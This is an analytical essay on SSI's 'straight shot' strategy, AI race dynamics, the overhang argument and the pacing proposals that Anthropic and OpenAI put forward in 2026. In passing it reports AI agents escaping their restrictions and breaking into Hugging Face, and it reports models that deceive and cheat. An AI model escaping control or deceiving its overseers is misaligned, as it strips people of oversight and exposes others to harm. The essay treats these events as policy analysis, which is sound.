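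SSI has investors too. When Patel asked how the company would make money, Sutskever said it was concentrating on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". Putting off the question gives SSI a good deal of freedom, but only as long as its investors accept the delay.

In August 2026 Globes reported that some of SSI's investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards launching a product. It named Nvidia, Alphabet and the venture capital firm Sequoia among the investors, but didn't say which ones were pressing him. Globes attributed the claim only to unattributed estimates, so it is weak evidence about SSI in particular. The claim is still plausible, because SSI has no sales figures to show its investors and can show them only research or a product.

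The wider market suggests that investors can wait a while for a product. The Economist counted 29 "neolabs", research laboratories founded within a two-year period, often by people who had left large AI companies. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, they had raised $23 billion between them and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial, so at least 19 had found investors without selling anything.

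These laboratories are still young, and many may not have finished a product yet. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and has already launched a tool for customising models. The funding is also unevenly spread. The Economist put SSI's funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, which would be about a third of the laboratories' combined total if that total includes Nvidia's investment. Globes put it at $7 billion. Investors backed Sutskever without a product, but they may not do the same for a less famous founder.

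Even $8 billion would last less than 11 months at the rate OpenAI was projected to spend on research computing in 2025. SSI can make it last much longer if Sutskever is right about how little computing his ideas need. Otherwise it has to raise more, and each new round gives investors a chance to ask for a product. Unlike most investors, Nvidia also sells the chips that SSI may need. Globes thought Nvidia would probably recover its investment through SSI's chip purchases. In that case, Nvidia could profit even if SSI never sold anything, as long as SSI kept buying more computing power.

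## Whether public releases speed up the race

A laboratory that sells nothing gives its rivals no product to copy or fear. If public releases make other developers hurry and take fewer safety precautions, iterative deployment adds risks that won't appear in the releasing company's own safety record.

A release could speed up rivals in three ways. It may prove to researchers elsewhere that an approach can work. It may show that the approach can be profitable, which attracts investors and new competitors. Or it may threaten a rival's existing business, forcing the rival to respond even if it has learned nothing technical. A developer can also prove that an approach works by publishing a paper or a test score, so a straight-shot laboratory would have to keep its results secret as well as its models.

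### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. Three weeks later the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper reported that Google was planning more than 20 new AI products, had created a faster ethics review process, and was reconsidering how much risk it would accept.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used an OpenAI model. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested it beforehand had called it a "pathological liar", and that the head of the review team had overruled colleagues who thought it wasn't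 ready.

The threat to its search business best explains Google's response to ChatGPT. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said at the time that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Google already knew that chatbots were possible. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and in 2021 it had announced a conversational model called LaMDA, which it kept from most of the public, partly for fear of damaging its reputation. ChatGPT had also made little money by the time Google responded.

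ChatGPT probably led Google to release its chatbot earlier, but nobody knows how much earlier. Google had begun letting some people try LaMDA in August 2022. OpenAI had also been selling developers access to models much like the one behind ChatGPT for months without alarming Google. Google became alarmed because so many people liked ChatGPT. A developer that releases models in small steps may therefore set off a race with a release it considers technically minor.

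### From o1 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI previewed o1 on 12 September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and it published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more reasoning time. It explained little about the method and hid the model's raw reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after the o1 preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, it released R1 with open weights and published its method. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1.

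OpenAI's o1 preview probably helped DeepSeek most by proving that lengthening a model's reasoning could improve its results. In its R1 paper, DeepSeek credited OpenAI with doing this first. But in February 2024, seven months before o1, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1, so it was already working on the problem. The preview may have helped it decide which of its projects to back. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on its models' answers. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, although the web text it used contained some of them.

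The release of DeepSeek's R1 also put pressure on OpenAI. A week later, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", without saying which. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after that, but it had already planned to do so around the end of January.

DeepSeek would probably have learned the main lesson even if OpenAI had only sold o1 or only published the graphs. To prevent that, OpenAI would have had to keep the work entirely secret.

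### Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude

Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it. In a February 2026 interview reported in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026), Amodei said the company had worried that releasing it would start an arms race and leave too little time for safety work. He called the decision "very commercially expensive".

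The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank known as CSET, discussed this decision in *Decoding Intentions* (October 2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that cost the sender something if it fails to honour them. Talk is cheap, so an observer learns more about a company's intentions from what it is willing to pay. CSET distinguished four kinds of signal:

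- A sender ties its hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.
- It sinks costs by paying up front, for instance for testing facilities.
- It accepts installment costs, which it will have to pay in the future.
- It accepts reducible costs, which it pays up front but may later recover, for instance by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

The paper treated the delay of Claude as an installment cost. By waiting until another company had a comparable product, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Altman complained to Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, that the paper was too critical of the company. He then tried to have her removed, shortly before the board dismissed him.

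Anthropic's restraint seems to have achieved little. OpenAI started the race a few months later, so Anthropic gained those few months at most. Anthropic also didn't publicly explain its decision until March 2023, so rivals didn't know about the restraint and could hardly copy it when doing so would have mattered.

OpenAI may have known about Claude before Anthropic released it. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to launch ChatGPT after word spread among staff that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If the report is right, Claude contributed to the race even though Anthropic had held it back to avoid one. OpenAI had other reasons to launch, but the report makes it difficult to argue that withholding a product is enough to keep rivals from rushing.

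Anthropic later stopped waiting for others. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises the argument of a critic who claims that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that they would release only "second-best" models, and then released Claude 3 Opus and other models that Anthropic itself placed at the frontier. Whether this broke a promise depends on what was said in private, but the releases ended whatever protection the earlier practice had given.

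Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but announced the model and, as *The Deferral Trap* notes, published a 244-page system card about it. The disclosure was useful to defenders, but every rival also learned from it that such a model was possible.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level, and otherwise succeeds, so the other teams' precautions make no difference.

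Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than risk-taking. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

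*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if that is more than 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the same reasoning gives *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.

If every team knows everything, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up could draw level by cutting its own to *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. The leader can prevent this only by setting *s* no higher than Δ/*e*, so a narrower lead leaves it less room for precautions.

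The overall risk of disaster is the average of 1 − *s* for the winner over all the capabilities that chance might produce. The formulas give these results:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

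Suppose two teams in the first row have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk is 20%. If it learns that its rival is only 0.2 behind, it cuts its safety level to 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If the rival were at 0.4 instead, learning this would let the leader take every precaution. Knowing a rival's capability therefore reduces risk in uneven races but increases it in close ones, and with these numbers the increase is larger on average. The third row is an exception because risk-taking matters so much there that a leader who doesn't know its rival's capability is usually reckless anyway.

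A release gives rivals this kind of information, so the model offers some support for SSI's secrecy. It also counts against founding SSI, because with these numbers, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk regardless of what the teams know. A new laboratory adds a competitor even if it releases nothing, as long as the others take it seriously.

Some of the assumptions fit AI laboratories quite well. Precautions delay development, as OpenAI's pause in September 2026 did. The leading companies are close together. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Enmity between countries seems high, since he insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first. It is probably lower between American companies, some of whose leaders used to work together.

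Other assumptions in the model fit public releases badly. It assumes a single race with one winner, whereas companies have released dozens of models and could recover from most of their mistakes. That assumption fits a race to superintelligence better, if the first such system really would decide everything. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It assumes that safety work slows a team down, but some safety work also improves the product and so need not slow a company down. Finally, it fixes capabilities from the start, so no team can learn from another, as R1's developers seem to have learned from o1. The model therefore probably understates the effect of releases.

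### The overhang argument

Altman replies that holding AI back would lead to faster and more dangerous progress later. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he argued that the safest outcome was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly. If it arrived early, there would be less of a "compute overhang", or spare computing power that developers could immediately use to scale up a new system. He also thought that developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon.

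The argument assumes that releases speed up discovery more than they speed up the building of data centres. Suppose that without releases the world's stock of AI chips doubles every two years, and somebody discovers how to build AGI after ten. The stock will then be 32 times its present size. Now suppose that releases bring the discovery forward to year six but attract enough money to double the stock every year. The stock will then be 64 times its present size, so the overhang will be twice as large even though AGI comes four years sooner. With the stock doubling every year, releases would reduce the overhang only if the discovery came before year five.

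Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $150 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and around $400 billion in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI plans to spend about seven times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2024. Altman has encouraged this growth. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand the world's production of chips, which is hard to reconcile with his worry about an overhang.

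A developer can move these chips to new work quickly, so he could not rule out an overhang by pointing out that they are busy. If OpenAI found a way tomorrow to automate its research, it could stop serving some of its customers and run many thousands of copies of the new system instead.

Altman's prediction of gradual progress has held up better, at least on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But progress on the index has sped up since 2024, so releases have not given people much more time to prepare either. Investment might have grown without ChatGPT, since companies were already building larger models before it, but it is hard to believe it would have grown this fast.

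### Secrecy and rumour

Another argument for openness is that rivals who cannot see a project will overestimate its progress. Physicists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany was building one, but the German project never came close. Around 1960 many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but satellite photographs then showed that it had only a handful.

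Nobody in the race model makes this mistake, because every team knows how likely each level of capability is. In the example above, a leader at 1.6 with a rival at 0.4 could choose complete safety and stay ahead. If it believed a rumour that the rival was at 1.4, it would needlessly cut its safety to 0.2.

Companies are not states at war, and the evidence from AI is thinner. The best example is the Atlantic's account of why OpenAI hurried to launch ChatGPT. AI companies have also struggled to keep secrets. Reuters reported on the research behind o1 in November 2023, ten months before OpenAI announced the model. SSI may be able to hide its methods, but rivals know that it exists, that Sutskever runs it and that it has raised billions of dollars, and they can guess at what he has found.

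Secrecy would reduce the pressure on rivals most if they thought the project was going badly, but a laboratory that keeps raising money will have trouble convincing them that it is.

### Promises made under competition

The teams in the race model would do better if they all agreed to be careful, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest building enough trust for such agreements. But a runner-up that trails by Δ can break an agreement on complete safety and win by cutting its safety to just under 1 − Δ. It gains from this whenever Δ is smaller than the enmity, *e*. With two teams, an *e* of 1 and a μ of 2, that is the case in three races out of four. An agreement that nobody can check therefore offers little protection in a close race.

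Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company could not implement adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company cited competitive pressure and the absence of federal rules, according to TBPN Digest's *anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A spokeswoman said that safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level".

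The new rule looks much like *s* = Δ/*e*, with more caution when the lead is larger. It is probably a more honest description of what any company would do under pressure. But it gives the least protection in a close race, where danger is greatest in the model. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has also said it expects to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same.

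Support for slowing down together grew in the summer of 2026. In July, 1,134 staff at AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts it among the calls that preceded OpenAI's proposal. Staff from competing companies signed, so the letter was more than one company's attempt to hold back another, but the signatories could not commit their employers to anything.

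#### Amodei's two essays

In September the head of one of those employers, Amodei (2026), took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks an extra year or two to study them before they reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Like Anthropic's *Core views*, this argument supports building strong models but does not require releasing them.

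He proposed three steps: putting evaluators inside every frontier company, coordinating between companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Governments were less keen. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold China back.

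Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Much of the industry would then resemble a group of straight-shot laboratories. They would threaten one another's markets less often, but they would still be racing, and the public would see less of the race.

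*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) defends Anthropic's part in the race. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices spread to others. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". thezvi replies that Anthropic therefore makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. Amodei grants that a company can also set an example from second place, but he doesn't show that the added benefit of being first justifies the extra speed.

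Anthropic has given up some speed. It postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The delay goes further than the Responsible Scaling Policy seems to require, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but they came out before the essay, so they don't show how Google will respond.

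In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) is much less impressed by Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. He supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations away once AI can fully automate its own improvement, in which case 14 days per generation adds up to only 12 weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would add 12 to 18 months, which is at least close to the year or two he hopes for.

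Amodei wants a law to slow frontier AI because one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Companies that agree to slow down together may also break competition law, so he suggests limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports.

The overhang argument applies to this plan too. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. A regulator would block models that passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but companies could keep buying chips while they waited, then make a larger jump in capability once the regulator let them continue. The regulator could limit the size of that jump by setting thresholds close together, but Amodei doesn't propose any particular values.

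#### OpenAI's capability limits

Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and to relax those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, this would mainly mean showing that people can still monitor the model.

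Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had already proposed special oversight for superintelligent systems in a 2023 statement with Ilya Sutskever. According to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, the three wanted to focus on systems far more powerful than existing technology and not apply similar standards to weaker ones. The 2026 proposal adds a way of measuring progress. It builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

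The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words), it is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Lower is better.

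Perplexity changes smoothly and is difficult to improve by training for a particular exam. But it depends on the text and on how a developer divides the text into tokens, so two laboratories' figures may not be comparable. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges this, and also that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. That is a serious gap, because step-by-step reasoning is how o1 improved so much on its predecessors. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect the difference that better software made to GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside it.

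OpenAI has published its own perplexity scores, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Constantin points out that the proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### Whether developers need to see each other's systems

OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". These commitments all depend on some knowledge of rivals, though not all on the same knowledge.

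| Commitment | What someone has to know about rivals | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | How far behind they are | Anthropic, mostly from their public models |
| Anthropic's conditional pause | Whether they have really slowed down | Evaluators inside each company, or a government |
| Amodei's legal thresholds | Whether their safety has kept up with their capabilities | A regulator that can block training and release |
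| OpenAI's capability limits | Their perplexity, and whether people can monitor their models | OpenAI does not say |

Public models have become an unreliable guide to how far ahead a company is, because companies now keep strong models internal for months. Anthropic might think its lead was large enough to pause when a rival's unreleased model was already better. Rumours encourage the opposite mistake of failing to pause because of an imaginary rival.

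The race model gives a reason to keep rivals from learning one another's capabilities, but not one another's precautions, which they need to know about for an agreement to work. Evaluators could in principle confirm that a company has kept its promises without revealing how strong its models are. Amodei gives them roughly this role, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting voluntary standards to work better with the "verifiability" they provide. OpenAI's published perplexity scores reveal capability before anyone has agreed on how to check safety. If rivals respond by publishing theirs and the scores are close, each company may feel more pressure to hurry.

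Separating information about a model's precautions from information about its capabilities would be difficult in practice, because the precautions a model needs depend on what it can do. A regulator, at least, would have to know both, but it could keep the capability figures confidential, as bank supervisors do with much of what they learn.

A straight-shot laboratory could join such an agreement without releasing a product, but it would have to admit evaluators its rivals trusted and let them report whether it was following the agreed precautions. If it refused, its rivals could not tell whether it had slowed down, and they would have less reason to slow down themselves. Sutskever expects competitors to begin cooperating on safety as AI becomes more powerful, but a laboratory as secretive as his would be one of the harder ones to include.

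## Sutskever's change of mind and what his company has done since

In early 2025, SSI still planned to release nothing before superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. The company had about 20 employees and made job candidates leave their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks wireless signals, before entering the office. Sutskever had told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's.

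By late 2025, Sutskever was less sure about the plan. In *Ilya Sutskever*, published on 25 November 2025, he answered "Maybe" when Patel asked whether SSI still intended a straight shot to superintelligence.

### The answer he gave Patel

Sutskever still saw a lot of merit in staying out of day-to-day competition, but gave two reasons SSI might change course. The first, which he called pragmatic, was that superintelligence might take a long time to build. The second was that he thought it valuable for the best and most powerful AI to be out in the world and affecting it.

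He didn't explain why long timelines would matter, but money is the obvious reason. Later in the interview he estimated that an AI able to learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. SSI had raised $3 billion, which comes to $600 million a year over five years but only $150 million a year over 20. Without income, the company would find the longer wait much harder to survive. Because SSI might sell something just to stay in business, the pragmatic reason doesn't show that Sutskever thinks releases make AI safer.

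His other reason does concern safety. When Patel asked why anyone would build superintelligence directly, Sutskever weighed escaping the market's "rat race" against the benefit of letting the world see powerful AI, "because that's the only way you can communicate it". Patel began to rephrase this as communicating an idea, and Sutskever corrected him: "Communicate the AI, not the idea." He said that reading an essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but it cannot compare with seeing an AI do it. He called this a reason for SSI "to not be quite straight shot".

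### Three claims about release

Sutskever made three separate claims about release and was much surer of some than of others, so some of these remarks make him sound more convinced of iterative deployment than he was.

Sutskever was most confident that a developer would release superintelligence itself gradually, which he said would be part of any plan, including a straight shot. Gradual release is consistent with SSI's founding statement, because a laboratory could build superintelligence in secret, let a hundred people use it, and then let in ten thousand. This would limit how many people an ordinary fault harmed, but nobody would have practiced with a weaker system first. It would also offer little protection against a system that could do its full damage from a small release.

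Sutskever also said that he had changed his mind over the past year and now placed more importance on "AI being deployed incrementally and in advance". This is closer to OpenAI's position, because "in advance" implies that people should encounter weaker systems before superintelligence arrives. He didn't say how weak those systems should be, how early people should see them, or which companies should release them.

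Sutskever was least definite about whether SSI would release any weaker systems. He warned that he was going to hedge, then said that his change of mind "may back-propagate into the plans of our company". (Backpropagation carries the error in a neural network's output back through its earlier layers so that they can be adjusted.) He could believe in releasing weaker systems without SSI doing so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already release many of them.

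But his own technical views make it harder to leave the job to others. He told Patel that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", and that nobody yet knew how to build the kind of AI he had in mind. If SSI's system turns out as different as he hopes, ChatGPT won't have shown people what is coming, and only SSI or another laboratory with the same idea could. Yet he also expected rivals to learn from the release of such a system that "something different is possible" and try to work out how to do it. A release that informed the public would therefore also encourage competitors, much as o1 seems to have encouraged DeepSeek. Sutskever didn't say how he would weigh the two effects.

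### Why he thinks people must see powerful AI

Sutskever compares imagining future AI to imagining being old and frail. People can talk about it and try to picture it, but then they return to a reality in which they aren't old and frail. He thinks most people who work on AI also struggle to imagine future systems, because those systems will be so unlike the ones they see every day. He considers power "the whole problem" with AGI, so people who can't imagine the power can't really understand the problem. His solution is that "you've got to be showing the thing".

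Sutskever expects people who see powerful AI to take it seriously and then behave differently. That doesn't require users to find any faults. When Patel brought up the repairs that had made aircraft and Linux safer, Sutskever talked about gradual release and continual learning instead. OpenAI similarly says that first-hand use brings people into the debate about AI. But it also relies heavily on the claim that a laboratory can't find every fault by itself, whereas Sutskever is mainly interested in persuasion.

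SSI would need a great many users with varied purposes to find rare faults, but it might persuade lawmakers, rivals and the press with a good demonstration on its own computers. Viewers may suspect the company of picking its best examples, however, especially if it is raising money. Anthropic's warnings about Mythos met similar suspicion, even though many organisations had used the model. Letting sceptics choose their own tasks would be more convincing, but that is close to a restricted release.

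Sutskever's argument also has a weakness that he partly acknowledges. He says AI doesn't feel powerful now because it makes mistakes, such as when a coding model fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. People who see this may conclude that there is little to fear. If so, releasing weak systems could teach them the wrong lesson, and only a system good enough to impress them would help. Such a system might already be close to dangerous, which would leave less time to act on what they had learned.

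### A superintelligence that learns on the job

Sutskever also imagines superintelligence as a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows very little but is eager to learn, and who could become a programmer or a doctor. He thinks the terms "AGI" and "pre-training" have led people to expect a finished mind that can already do everything. By that standard, he says, a human being isn't an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and depend on continual learning. Deploying a system that still has to learn would include a period of trial and error.

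Patel pointed out that copies of such a model could learn many jobs at once and pool what they had learned, so the combined model might in effect become superintelligent even if it never redesigned itself. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible, but expected companies to specialise. He thought that once one company had invested heavily in becoming very good at something, others wouldn't want to learn it from scratch.

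This picture makes it less clear what counts as a straight shot. An AI that resembles a 15-year-old who hasn't yet learned medicine doesn't exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. SSI could release such a learner as the superintelligence it had promised, and most of the learner's abilities would then develop in public.

Training would also continue after release. Developers now generally fix a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, before they release it, so they test roughly what users will get. A model that learns on the job would keep changing, and after six months the copies in a hospital and a bank would differ from each other and from the version that passed the tests.

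Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of its AI, each copy updates its weights once a week, and one update in 10,000 introduces a serious fault. The copies make 26,000 updates in six months. If the updates are independent, the company should expect 2.6 serious faults, and the chance of at least one is about 93%. If it then merges what the copies have learned, one fault could spread to all of them. These numbers are invented, and real updates might be far safer, but even a very small risk per update can be too large over this many updates.

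OpenAI was able to withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o by restoring the previous one, but doing the same with a model that keeps learning after release would erase everything it had learned since the earlier version. A hospital that had spent months training its copy might object. Users could also teach the model bad habits by rewarding flattery or deliberately misleading it. According to Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, earlier attempts to make models learn during use led to uncontrolled loss of information or of safety restraints.

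Continual learning would speed up the feedback loop in iterative deployment but give the developer less control over it. A model might correct a mistake the same day, but nobody at the company would have chosen the correction or checked its side effects. OpenAI would need to repeat its deployment simulation, which tests an unreleased model on old conversations, for every copy as it changed. A good record early in a release would also be less reassuring, because the model would have been less experienced then. It might cross a dangerous capability threshold while working for a customer, months after the developer had tested for it.

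The consequences are more serious for a straight shot, because SSI planned to release its superintelligence once it was ready, and a system that has to learn medicine in a hospital can't be ready before it starts work there. A laboratory of about 50 people has few jobs for it to do. The main one would be AI research, and Patel worried that a system doing that work could make itself more and more capable. At best, SSI could take a straight shot to the learner. It would then have to deploy iteratively, with a much stronger system than OpenAI began with and none of OpenAI's experience.

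Before release, SSI would need good evidence that the system would go on behaving well whatever it learned. Sutskever thinks current models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations. He suggests that AI's grasp of human values, and its ability to act on them, may be fragile for the same reason. If SSI solved this problem, the results of tests done before release might still hold months later. But Sutskever said that questions about what better generalisation would do for alignment were "still unanswerable".

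Without that breakthrough, a developer could let a copy learn for a month, freeze its weights, test it, and release the result as a new version. This would be safer than continuous updating, but it would be iterative deployment.

### His forecasts after a year

Sutskever predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would start to collaborate on safety, AI companies would become "much more paranoid", and governments and the public would want to act. Much of this happened in 2026, though not always for the reason he gave.

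OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun to cooperate when he spoke, and he cited a "first small step" they had taken. In 2026 both companies agreed to host outside evaluators, and their leaders proposed ways to pace development. They also joined Google, Microsoft and others in the call for better cryptography that Zvi reported in *AI #197* in December. But they kept competing. In August the Center for AI Safety described OpenAI as "racing intensely" with Anthropic, and said the leading developers were racing to build AI that could create its own successors without people.

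In July Nvidia formed an alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, IBM and others to share open-source AI safety tools. The companies that mattered most, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not join, according to 余 (2026) in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*. Their absence is weak evidence against the forecast, because they may just have disliked the alliance's focus on open-source software.

AI companies became more cautious in some respects. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. But OpenAI had still chosen to build and offer a model it rated "Critical", and planned to extend access within weeks to every approved customer in its Daybreak Red programme. Earlier in the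 year, Anthropic had dropped its old pledge to pause.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of misusing confidential information. Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026) reports that the three rejected the accusation in an open letter and warned that other employees might now be afraid to raise concerns. Wang said her dismissal was connected to an executive's sensitive email, which she had opened by accident and reported immediately. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right, but if the researchers are right, OpenAI had become more fearful of leaks while making it harder for staff to warn of danger.

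The forecast about governments and the public was the most accurate. The US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June, Illinois introduced mandatory audits in July, and most Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that campaigners planned a protest at Anthropic on 19 November, the day of its stock market debut. A week later, he reported in *AI #196* that senators were calling for action.

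None of this establishes that people changed because they had seen powerful AI. OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had escaped their restrictions, and those escapes alone may have made the company careful. Anthropic's decision to postpone training fits Sutskever's explanation better, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

Sutskever also hoped that somebody would cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, although he wasn't sure how. OpenAI's November proposal for capability limits is a looser version of this, because the limits could keep rising.

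His prediction that current methods would peter out looks weaker after a year. Zvi reports in the same *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. After METR's report on Anthropic's research, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made his baseline an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In *AI #194*, Zvi reports that Paul Christiano saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", though Zvi himself thought people had revised their timelines too much. Sutskever could reply that mathematics is unusually suitable for current training methods because computers can check proofs, and that a model may still be poor at learning an unfamiliar job.

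If the shorter timelines are right, SSI has less practical reason to abandon the straight shot. But anyone who thinks people must see powerful AI before superintelligence arrives has much less time to show it to them.

### The Nvidia partnership

On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a long-term partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, its largest public step since the interview. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that its investment and its new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its computing power by an order of magnitude. SSI expected the increase to take no more than 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026).

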